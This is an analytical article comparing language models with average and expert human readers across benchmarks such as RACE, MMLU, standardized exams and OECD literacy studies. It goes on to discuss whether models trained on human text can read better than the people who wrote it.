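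Models passed the crowd workers in the first half of 2019, about two years after RACE appeared. XLNet, which held the top GLUE score that July, got about 82% on RACE. By March 2020, a combination of models from the chip company Nvidia had reached about 91%. The yearly gain had fallen from about 17 percentage points to about 12, but measured in log-odds it had risen from about 0.8 to about 1.1.

So models covered about 70% of the log-odds distance from the crowd workers to the ceiling in roughly a year. That figure understates how close they came to the ceiling. If the Nvidia system matched the answer key by luck on a quarter of the faulty questions, its 91% overall means it got about 95% of the sound questions right. A higher score on RACE would be little evidence of whether a system read better than an excellent human reader, because both would be close to the limit of what the test can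 measure.

### Non-specialists and experts on MMLU

MMLU has a much wider gap between its two human levels, but much of the gap comes from knowledge. One question asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a sign warning trespassers, drives up a hermit's driveway and is injured by an explosive charge the hermit buried there. Almost any adult can follow the story, but choosing between the answers takes some knowledge of the law. Other questions are about the blood vessels of the neck or the sum of a series of complex numbers.

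The lower level is the 34.5% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for crowd workers. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest, their score is k + (1 − k)/4, and 34.5% corresponds to a k of about 13%. The workers may have read well but not known the subjects. The figure is also poorly established. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), published two years later, described what its researchers believed was the first attempt to have people answer MMLU questions.

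The upper level, 89.8%, is an estimate. Many of MMLU's questions come from practice material for real exams, such as the American medical licensing exam, where a test taker at the 95th percentile gets around 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score for each exam where they could find it and made what they called an educated guess where they couldn't. Nobody is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once, so the figure represents a group of strong candidates, each answering questions in one field.

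Models passed the lower level in 2020. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 32.4% even after extra training on multiple-choice questions. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on many question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. Both models' knowledge was very uneven. GPT-3 got 69% on American foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, which is no better than guessing. Both scored below the expert level in all 57 subjects.

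OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first to pass the expert level, scoring 90.0% in December 2023, but it generated 32 answers to each question and looked for agreement among them. With the usual method it scored below GPT-4. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in September 2024 with a single answer per question. The crossing therefore took about three and a half years if Gemini Ultra's result counts, and a little over four if the model must give a single answer.

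The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis put a similar gap, two to three years, between the average human and the domain expert, but dated both milestones later. The two results aren't independent, because both rest largely on academic questions.

In log-odds, the gap between the human levels is about 2.8 on MMLU and 1.8 on RACE. Models rose from GPT-3's MMLU score to the expert level at about 0.6 or 0.7 log-odds a year, somewhat slower than on RACE. This comparison counts correct guesses as knowledge, which affects low scores most. It also ignores MMLU's faulty questions, which limit even an expert in every subject to about 93.5%.

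A model that scores above 89.8% on MMLU shows broader knowledge across the 57 subjects than any one person has. In a single subject, the same score would only make it comparable to a strong exam candidate, and one candidate in twenty does better. MMLU is an even weaker measure of reading, because a model may have gone from 44% to 90% mostly by learning more facts, while its ability to follow a story hardly changed.

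### Exams that rank their test takers

University entrance exams have an advantage over research benchmarks because hundreds of thousands of people take them every year, and the testing companies publish how the scores are spread. A model's percentile therefore has a clear meaning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got these results on three exams that test reading, with the percentile showing the approximate share of test takers who scored lower:

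- **SAT reading and writing**, for college applicants: GPT-3.5 scored 670 out of 800, the 87th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 710, the 93rd.
- **GRE verbal**, for graduate school applicants: GPT-3.5 scored 154 out of 170, the 63rd percentile, and GPT-4 scored 169, the 99th.
- **LSAT**, for law school applicants: GPT-3.5 scored 149, the 40th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 163, the 88th.

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 to the public in ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Judged by these release dates, models went from the bottom half of LSAT test-takers to the top eighth in under four months. This exaggerates the speed, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT. It is more accurate to say that the improvement took one generation of model, built over a year or two.

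These percentiles compare models with other test takers, not with average adults. People who take the LSAT or GRE have usually finished or nearly finished a university degree, so an average adult would probably score below the median on both. If so, models passed the average adult before they passed the median test taker, and the climb from average adult to GPT-4's level took longer than the exam results show. On the SAT and GRE, GPT-3.5 was already above the median, so these results don't show when models passed it.

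Some of the questions had appeared in the models' training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Removing them made no difference on the SAT and GRE. On the LSAT, GPT-4 did better without them, and *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) puts it at the 97th percentile on the unseen questions, instead of the 88th. Having some questions in the training data evidently didn't inflate the score. The gap also shows how much a percentile can change with the set of questions.

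The LSAT of the time also included logic puzzles, such as working out who can sit next to whom. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) separated these from the reading questions and gave two human levels for each exam, the average test taker and the top 1%. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4 got 87.7% of the LSAT reading questions right but only 33.9% of the logic puzzles. The human levels on the LSAT were 56% and 91%, so GPT-4 read far better than the average test taker and slightly worse than the top 1%. On SAT English it scored 88.8%, against human levels of 66% and 94%.

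GPT-4 scored 93.8% on one reading exam, the English part of China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao. That is above the 91% that the top 1% of test takers reach, but English is a foreign language for them. On the Gaokao's Chinese exam, which tests them in their own language, GPT-4 scored 61.4% the same year, below the human average of 65%.

Zhong and colleagues calculated the human levels by rescaling whole-exam scores to a maximum of 100. As a result, SAT English and SAT mathematics share the same pair of human levels, as do all three parts of the LSAT. Exam scores also differ from percentages of correct answers, because an applicant who gets everything wrong on the SAT still receives 400 of 1600 points. A model that scores three points above or below one of these levels has not clearly passed or missed it.

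The models also took the SAT English questions without the passages. GPT-4, given a few worked examples, still got 63.6% right, when guessing would give about 25%. It may have memorized the exams, or the wording of the options may have hinted at the answers. Part of its 88.8% score with the passages therefore didn't come from reading them. Human test takers could probably also beat guessing without the passages, but nobody tested them.

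GPT-4 did poorly on two of the exams that OpenAI included. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which high school students take for college credit, it scored 2 out of 5, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. It also scored 2 on the exam in English language and composition. GPT-3.5 had got the same marks on both, even though GPT-4 had improved on its GRE verbal score from the 63rd to the 99th percentile. The Advanced Placement exams include essays, so part of the weakness may have been in writing. But students write those essays about poems and prose they have just read, which is closer to ordinary literary reading than choosing among four options.

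GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal part of the GRE, which left almost no room for later models to show improvement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that two leading models from a year later, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both scored 167, but a two-point difference so close to the maximum means little. SAT reading questions could still separate models. GPT-4o got 82.1% of them right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.1%, compared with 61.3% for a version of GPT-3.5.

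A score at the 99th percentile isn't superhuman. About 340,000 people take the GRE each year, so about 3,400 score in the top 1%. Most of those are within a point or two of the maximum, so their scores don't show how the best of them would compare with GPT-4.

### The OECD's study of adult literacy

Only one major study compares AI reading with the measured performance of the average adult. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests a cross-section of people aged 16 to 65. Its literacy questions use everyday material such as notices, articles and charts. The easiest ask for a fact in a short text that uses the same words as the question. The hardest involve several long texts on unfamiliar topics, with information that points to a wrong answer.

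For the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), 11 computer scientists rated in 2021 whether AI could answer each of the 57 literacy questions. They based their ratings on what they thought a research team could build in a year with existing techniques and a million dollars, without running a system on the test. A question counted as solvable if most of the experts who gave a definite answer thought AI could answer it. The OECD had run a similar exercise in 2016, with six of the same experts.

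The experts judged that AI could answer 55% of the questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. The OECD attributes the rise to pretrained language models, which first appeared in 2018.

According to the survey, an average adult can expect to answer 90% of the easiest questions correctly, 68% at the next level, 43% at the third and 20% at the hardest, or about 51% overall when weighted by the number of questions at each level. The experts' 2016 rating for AI on the same questions was close to this overall and at the three harder levels (71%, 48% and 20%). By their judgement, AI reached the average adult's level in about 2016 and was well above it five years later.

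It is less clear how far above the average adult AI was. The OECD announced that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy, because AI's expected results in 2021 resembled those of adults at Level 3 of the survey's proficiency scale, and 90% of adults are at Level 3 or below. But about half of the adults at Level 3 would do better than a system that matches the typical adult at that level. It would be more careful to say that AI could outperform all adults below Level 3 and some of those at Level 3, which is clearly fewer than 90%. The OECD's figure has some support, since the experts thought AI would do about as well as Level 4 adults on the hardest questions, though there were only 12 of those.

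The experts also disagreed widely. Their average ratings of AI ranged from 46% to 100%, and a fifth of all their answers were "maybe" or "don't know". Much of the disagreement came from how general a system they had in mind. Some imagined a program trained for questions like these, and others one that could read anything. One expert lowered his rating between 2016 and 2021 because he had started to assume a more general system. Even so, the ratings from the six people who took part both times rose from 48% to 85%, a larger increase than in the full groups.

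The experts' 2016 rating of AI looks too high next to the results on RACE. In 2017, the best models got 44% on its questions for teenagers, far below the crowd workers. The two results can both be right if many of the adult survey's questions only require finding the matching sentence in a text. Some of the experts argued that shallow pattern matching would be enough for certain questions. But if the experts overrated AI in 2016, models reached the average adult's level later, perhaps around 2019, when they passed the crowd workers on RACE. Going from average to well above average would then have taken two or three years instead of five.

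The experts expected AI to answer all of the literacy questions by 2026. The three people who made forecasts for 2026 in an earlier round, in 2016, were more cautious. They expected AI to answer 91% of the questions at the third level and 80% at the hardest. The later group gave its ratings before ChatGPT came out, and the strong exam results of 2023 suggest that it was right to expect rapid progress. AI also has to interpret charts in several questions and click on or highlight the answer in some, which the experts thought might be harder for a computer than the reading.

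The OECD's direct tests of AI have used a different exam, PISA, which tests 15-year-olds internationally in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports how OpenAI's GPT models performed on it, and its *From PISA to AI* states that ChatGPT can outperform most students on such tests. That supports the forecast in a general way, but most 15-year-olds do not read as well as the best adults. Even a perfect score on the adult survey would not show whether AI reads at a superhuman level, because the survey measures how well a population copes with everyday texts, and a strong reader can answer its hardest questions.

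AI scores much lower on a newer OECD measure. Its language scale has five levels, from tasks that computers mastered long ago to matching human ability in every respect. In its latest published rating, which describes systems as of November 2024, the OECD put language models at level 3. The experts placed the models on the border with level 2 because they made up false information, did not reason soundly and could not learn as they went along, but settled on level 3 because the models met most of its other requirements.

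This rating is compatible with the exam results, because a system must show most of a level's listed abilities reliably and consistently to receive that level, and the scale covers speaking, writing and learning as well as reading. A model could read a passage better than nearly everyone and still miss level 4 because it can't learn from past conversations. The rating is also two years old and describes models such as GPT-4o, which much stronger ones have since replaced. No level on the scale corresponds to an average adult or an expert reader, so the rating is of little use for dating a crossing.

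### Dates and durations

The table lists the lower and upper human levels on each test, with the time models took to get from one to the other where the results allow an estimate.

| Test | Lower human level | Upper human level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Panel of crowd workers, passed by July 2019 | None | None |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly panels of crowd workers, passed around January 2021 | None | None |
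| RACE | Crowd workers, passed in early 2019 | Share of valid questions, 94.5%; models at about 91% by March 2020 | About 70% of the distance in a year |
| MMLU | Crowd workers, passed in 2020 | Estimated experts, passed between December 2023 and September 2024 | 3.5 to 4.3 years |
| LSAT | Median applicant, passed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 88th percentile, reached by March 2023 | One model generation |
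| GRE verbal | Median applicant, already passed by GPT-3.5 | 99th percentile, reached by March 2023 | Unknown |
| Gaokao English | Average applicant, already passed by GPT-3.5 | Top 1%, passed by April 2023 | Unknown |
| Survey of Adult Skills | Average adult, about 2016 by expert judgement | Typical Level 3 adult, about 2021 by expert judgement | About 5 years |

No row's upper level is as high as the best human reader. GRE verbal and Gaokao English come closest, since models scored in the top 1% of test takers on both, but thousands of people do that every year. The upper level for MMLU is a strong specialist in each subject, and the test measures knowledge as much as reading. The upper levels for the LSAT and the adult survey are lower, and the one for RACE isn't a human score.

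These durations are much shorter than the 20 to 35 years that game programs took to get from the level of an ordinary practised player to that of the champion, but they cover less of the human range. Comparing rates of improvement partly avoids this problem. If each question counts as an opponent, language models gained 100 to 200 Elo points a year on RACE and MMLU, while chess programs gained about 38 and Go programs 84. At the language models' rate, the 300 to 500 points that might separate an average reader from the best one would take one and a half to five years. This assumes progress is as fast near the top of the range as it was lower down, which none of these tests could measure.

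## Whether models trained on human text can read better than its authors

Progress in reading would slow near the top of the human range if a model that learns from human writing could never read better than the writers. Karpathy, and Silver and Sutton, argued that learning by imitation has such a limit. They treat pretraining as copying, but during pretraining the model has to predict what a particular writer will write next without being told who the writer is or what they have in mind.

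### Predicting a text is harder than writing it

Suppose a novel tells the story of Marta's umbrella. She arrives soaked and says, "Thanks for the umbrella." The next sentence starts with "Jonas", and the model has to give a probability to every word that could follow. The novelist knows that Marta is being sarcastic and simply writes "winced". The model has good reason to expect that word only if it has kept track of who had the umbrella when it rained. Training penalises the model by

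loss = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that takes the remark as ordinary thanks might give "winced" a probability of 5% and lose 4.3 bits. A model that catches the sarcasm might give it 40% and lose only 1.3.

The novelist, who knows what Marta meant, determines the correct answer in this exercise, so a rater who missed the sarcasm can't affect the result. In plenty of other writing, later lines also show what earlier ones meant, such as when someone complains that a joke fell flat or a judge quotes a clause and rules on what it means. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to read using better evidence than other readers' opinions, although many texts never reveal what their writers meant.

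Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that human ability sets no limit on what a model can learn from human text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a list on the internet might give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, the author of a scientific paper reports what happened in the laboratory, while the model has to predict it. People also make mistakes without trying, but a model has to predict which mistake a particular person is likely to make. A model that does this well need not be as error-prone as that person, just as an actress need not be as error-prone as the character she plays.

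*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, restates the argument, and its author admits they were confused about the point for a long time.

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky accepted his conclusion but not his reasoning. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that what a perfect predictor would have to know reveals little about what a real model learns with limited computing power. A person's random slips are almost impossible to predict, so a model gains almost nothing by trying. For systematic mistakes, the way that takes the least computation may be to imitate the thinking that led to them. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that a model trained on human text can't get smarter than the text.

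Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, compared predicting text to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but winning a third of the games takes no skill. Similarly, predicting text perfectly is hard, but a model can predict it imperfectly without being brilliant. Christiano also suggested a test of how much a model depends on copying people. Researchers could ask it to predict how a news story will turn out, and then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the model does better the second way, part of its ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected models to become much smarter than people eventually, but thought AI would transform the world well before that, so researchers would need experiments to find out how much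 copying mattered in the meantime.

A commenter called titotal argued that a model that learned to predict every human chess game would become very good at guessing the champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but a program built to win would still beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that writers often give the result of a game before the moves, so a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess if its prompt first stated that White wins. The equivalent for reading would be a prompt stating that the highest court upheld the following interpretation of a contract. But titotal was not persuaded that such a model would do more than match patterns in human games, and thought it a very inefficient way to learn chess. This approach also requires the model to know what makes an interpretation hold up, which is most of what a superhuman reader would need.

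### People and models at the same guessing game

Models already predict text much better than people do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested 60 people on a website run by Redwood Research. Each person saw the start of a random web text and guessed the next token, a word or piece of a word, then saw the right answer and guessed the one after it. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same collection of texts, and a model with about a thousandth as many parameters also beat every person.

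Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap between people and models probably came from the awkward way language models split words into pieces, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, though the models still led. In an earlier experiment cited in their paper, 50 people pooled their guesses about a podcast transcript and got 28%, against 36% for GPT-2.

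Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens rather than to make single guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to compare people and models on probabilities. They showed 54 people a text and two candidate tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 had produced, and asked how likely each was. They used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. People again did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less reliable, because it rests on only 120 passages and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Someone who read the passage well could still lose a lot of points for a poor sense of probability, for example by giving the right token a 1% chance when they really meant 20%.

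Some critics think the contest was unfair. The model receives text directly and has trained on little else, while a person has to look at a screen, learn an unfamiliar game and move a mouse. People may also predict words better during normal reading than when they stop to name one. Defenders of the comparison reply that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it doesn't have to read the numbers off a page. That is a good reply if we only care who predicts better. But the game was meant to provide evidence about language ability, and a person who scores 29% may still be an excellent proofreader.

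Models may also beat people at next-token prediction by knowing more. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* makes this point about the Redwood Research result, and Shlegeris and colleagues themselves note that predicting web text sometimes requires very broad knowledge. They add that predicting is a different skill from writing, because a predictor has to weigh every sensible continuation while a writer needs only one. GPT-2 could beat people at prediction while writing much less coherently.

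The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on human writing can become better than people at predicting text. It is much weaker evidence that models can become superhuman readers, because the small models that won the game were poor readers by any ordinary test.

### What models remember that readers forget

Psychologists have since studied the source of the models' advantage. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the time readers spend on each word. Until about 2022, better models matched these reading times more closely, but then the trend reversed. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, a 2026 opinion article by Oh and Linzen, argues that newer models fit worse because they easily predict words that still slow people down. It attributes this to more training data and better memory for both that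 data and the preceding words.

The effect of training data is easiest to see with facts. Many readers can't finish the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model that has learned the answer predicts "Tupelo". Models train on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, and they sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times. Oh and Linzen cite an analysis of reading times in which proper names were much more predictable to models than to people, and the difference was greatest for larger models.

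Models also remember the text in front of them almost perfectly. When a passage repeats, they predict the second copy almost word for word, which people can't do. This better memory may help with grammar too. Readers often can't tell who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", while models show little sign of trouble with such sentences. Some readers also accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" stands next to the verb, a kind of mistake models make far less often.

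These advantages don't count equally as better reading, because someone who loses track of a verb's subject has misread the sentence, while someone who doesn't know where Elvis was born only lacks a fact. Contracts are full of sentences built like the one about the rat, where readers can lose track of the subject. Models may therefore already be better than most people at this part of reading. But the evidence comes mainly from the probabilities they give to words, and a model that gives the right verb a high probability could still answer wrongly when asked who ate what.

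A model can predict text better than people do and still capture how people think. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models with people who completed sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and finds that larger models match people's answers better. Like Yudkowsky's actress, a model may get better at giving an ordinary person's answers while also having knowledge that person lacks.

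### How a model can beat all its teachers

A model that only imitates people can do better than any of them if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people answer six reading questions. Anna misreads questions 1 and 2, Ben misreads 3 and 4, and Carla misreads 5 and 6, so each of them gets four right. On every question, two of the three answers are correct, so a model trained on them gets all six right if it gives the most common answer.

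If the model picks its answers at random in those proportions, it also gets four right on average. If it always gives the most common answer, it gets all six. Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p to

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible answers)

At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and it gives the correct answer 67% of the time. This rises to 80% at T = 0.5 and 99.9% at T = 0.1.

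Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of online games, without showing them a board or explaining the rules. They trained three models only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. With the sampling temperature close to zero, the 1000 model played at a level of about 1450 to 1500. By the Elo formula, a player that strong would be expected to take more than 90% of the points against the best player in its training data. The advantage disappeared near a temperature of 1, as Zhang and colleagues had proved it must if every teacher (here, a player in the training data) is equally likely to answer every question.

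Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away the queen. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a dangerous position is often a reasonable one.

The 1300 model also reached about 1500, but the 1500 model did no better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in the stronger players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Players rated 1500 mostly go wrong because they don't know something, and their opponents don't know it either.

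If reading works like chess, averaging helps most when the people a model learns from are mediocre readers who make careless mistakes. It would carry a model quickly past the average adult, then stop helping long before the model reached the level of the best readers. In the invented test, if Anna and Ben both miss the sarcasm in question 1 and only Carla sees it, a model that gives the most common answer will miss it too.

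Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of several ordinary language models on SQuAD, a test in which readers find answers in a paragraph, and the models' scores went up. This shows only that models read better when they answer less randomly. They may still read no better than the people whose writing they learned from. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

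### Combining what different people know

A model can outperform the people it learns from in other ways. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on text written by simulated experts, who each knew only part of a fictional world of people and places. When the experts' mistakes were independent, the model could average them out. It got more than 80% of the facts right after training on 100 experts who each had only 20% right.

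Real people often share the same misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues therefore also tried experts with different specialities, who wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough of them, the model got nearly every fact right even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the whole. This works because lawyers write more about leases than astronomers do, so most of what a model reads about leases comes from people who understand them. It fails if people write just as much about subjects they misunderstand. In the simplest case, with experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

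average of [(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the writing − b's share)] > 0

where the average runs over all the questions in the test. In words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions where that expert is the better one.

The hardest case was a question that no expert could answer alone. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another might know where that writer was born, so the model must combine the two facts to name the birthplace of the book's author. After training on 80,000 such combinations, a model got 34% of new ones right. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common birthplace, would have got 20%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60%, although it knew almost all the separate facts.

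Understanding a long contract partly requires combining facts in this way, as when a clause on page 43 depends on a definition on page 3. So a model can in principle reach a reading that nobody who wrote its training data had. But the low score without written steps suggests that models learn this slowly from pretraining alone. Abreu and colleagues also used small models and simple made-up sentences, which lack nearly everything that makes real prose hard to interpret.

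### Rewards for right answers

Since about 2024, developers have added large amounts of training with checkable rewards. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training method subtracts the average reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right solutions get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
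4. It adjusts the model to make the steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing. So developers need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek give an idea of how much this helps reading. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, started from the same pretrained model as its earlier V3 but had much more training with checkable rewards. On a mathematics competition for American high school students, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 39.2%. On FRAMES, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, R1 scored 82.5% and V3 73.3%. On DROP, which requires counting or comparing things mentioned in a passage, R1 scored 92.2 and V3 91.6. R1 did slightly worse than V3 at following exact instructions.

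In log-odds, the gain was about 0.5 on FRAMES and about 1.8 in mathematics, so reading improved less than a third as much. DROP scores had little room to improve. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek also gave R1 other kinds of training. Still, some of the benefit seems to carry over to reading, mainly on questions that require combining several pieces of information. Neither reading test measures whether a model can tell that a remark is sarcastic.

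Other researchers have tried to give language models something like AlphaZero's self-play. In SPIRAL (2025), a small model played simple text games against copies of itself, with the winner decided by the rules. Training only on a three-card version of poker improved its results on mathematics and general reasoning tests by 8 to 9%. SPICE, from later that year, comes closer to reading. One copy of a model reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and another copy tries to answer without seeing the document. This training improved results by about 9% in mathematics and 10% in general reasoning.

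These gains are hard to interpret. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that a mathematics model from the Qwen family gained about 29 points on a test after training with correct rewards, and about 21 points with random rewards. Much of the improvement apparently came from abilities the model already had. SPIRAL's small model came from the same family, so its gains may have a similar explanation. SPIRAL and SPICE also measured their gains mostly on mathematics and academic questions, so they don't show that self-play makes a model better at understanding everyday writing, such as a letter.

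SPICE also shows why self-play is harder for reading than for poker. The answer key is based on the question-writing copy's reading of the document, so if that copy misreads a clause, the other copy loses points for interpreting it correctly.

### What remains of the ceiling

The chess models trained on weak players show that a model can outperform the people it learns from, but they don't rule out that averaging stops helping as the teachers get better. Nobody has shown that a model trained only to predict text can read better than the best people. In chess, where outperforming the best people would be easy to check, averaging the play of weak players produced a model of only average strength.

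Models trained on prediction may also be slow to learn the finer parts of reading. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed, pretraining gives every word equal weight, including the many that people don't care about. Suppose one word in 200 depends on catching sarcasm, and catching it lowers a model's loss on that word by 3 bits. The model's average loss then falls by only 0.015 bits. GPT-J, one of the models Shlegeris and colleagues tested, had an average loss of about 3.6 bits per token, so this would be a reduction of about 0.4%. A model with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by learning the names of a few thousand more towns.

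The shortage of ways to grade a model's reading is the most serious remaining part of the argument, because it also limits the methods that could make up for the weaknesses of imitation. It makes progress slower and more expensive, but it isn't a fixed limit. Training a model on lawyers' opinions won't correct a mistake that nearly all lawyers make, but training it on thousands of old contracts and the rulings that later settled their meaning might.

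## Where models still misread what ordinary adults understand

The exam results suggest that models passed the average adult some years ago, but a model can have a high average and still do badly on some kinds of text. Suppose an adult correctly interprets 90% of texts of every kind. A model that gets 40% right on one kind, which makes up a tenth of the total, and 99% right on the rest averages 93%, so it beats the adult overall but misreads most texts of that kind. If models have such weaknesses, they reached the average adult's level on every kind of text later than the exams imply, or haven't reached it yet.

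### Searching for weak spots

One way to find these patches is to test a model on slightly edited passages, called contrast sets. In the umbrella story, Marta arrives soaked and Jonas is waiting with her umbrella. Suppose the last sentence is changed to: "The umbrella, which Jonas had returned that morning, had blown inside out on the way." Marta is just as wet, but she did have her umbrella. A model that has only learned to connect wet clothes with a missing umbrella will get the original right and the edited version wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made edits like this to ten existing tests in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), and the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions.

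Adversarial testing, in which people hunt for a model's mistakes, is another way to find what models misread. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, workers wrote questions while a model tried to answer them, and the researchers collected the ones that fooled it. They then trained a new model and had the workers try to fool that one, continuing for a total of three increasingly difficult rounds.

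A test made only of a model's failures makes the model look worse than people, however well it reads. Suppose a person and a model each misread 5 passages in 100, and never the same ones. The model scores 0% and the person 100% on the passages the model misread, and the scores are reversed on the passages the person misread.

Researchers can also test comprehension by repeating or rewording a question. A reader who has understood a passage should give the same answer each time, so a model that changes its answer was probably unsure or guessing, but people change their answers too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people answered reworded questions about values consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. This is weak evidence about comprehension, because people can change their minds about values without misreading the question. *Reasoning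 as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which people answered questions such as where Chicago is for someone who faces it and then turns right, and later retried the ones they had missed. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, so some of their errors were probably slips and others real misunderstandings.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people got it right. They also wrote close variants of each question, with different names, a different order of clauses or a new layout,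 and a model had to get these wrong too. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image.

People had found 251 families easy enough, but an audit removed 115 of them for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults. So nearly half of the apparent cases of models failing where people succeed were flawed. Vendrow and colleagues found similar problems in the older benchmarks they checked.

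The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, so that one mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure. The five best averaged 86%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2.2% of its answers wrong. If those mistakes had been spread randomly, only 70% of families would have had all 16 answers right. The model did much better than that because it kept failing the same few questions. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so its remaining errors are mostly consistent misunderstandings. Across all 18 models in the study, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes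 got right.

People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, which is lower than the best models' scores on the full set. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that people found hard. The raters worked without calculators or other tools, and many of their mistakes were careless, such as missing a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

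Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them any question twice, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. But we can estimate a range for people who try each of the four questions in a family once. If a person has a 90.8% chance of getting each question right and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 0.908⁴, or 68%. If someone who gets one right always gets the other three right, it is 91%. Repeating the questions and requiring a correct answer every time could only lower these figures. The best models may therefore already be more consistent than most people, even on questions chosen to expose models' weaknesses.

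### What remains when the pictures are gone

About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, rather than failures of language understanding. Reading handwriting or distorted signs is closer to language understanding, and models are still bad at it compared with people, who found it one of the easiest categories. This weakness matters for tasks like reading old letters, but it doesn't show that models misunderstand words once they have read them correctly.

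Of the 57 text-only families, the nine best models would get 83% to 97% entirely right, so the best model would fail only about two. Kelly and colleagues also report a reasoning and language category with 18 families, a few of which include pictures. Three models reached the highest score there, 88.9%, or 16 families. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.3% on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

Eighteen families are too few to establish much about language. Only three of them, with 12 questions in total, test whether a model understands sarcasm, hints and other implied meanings.

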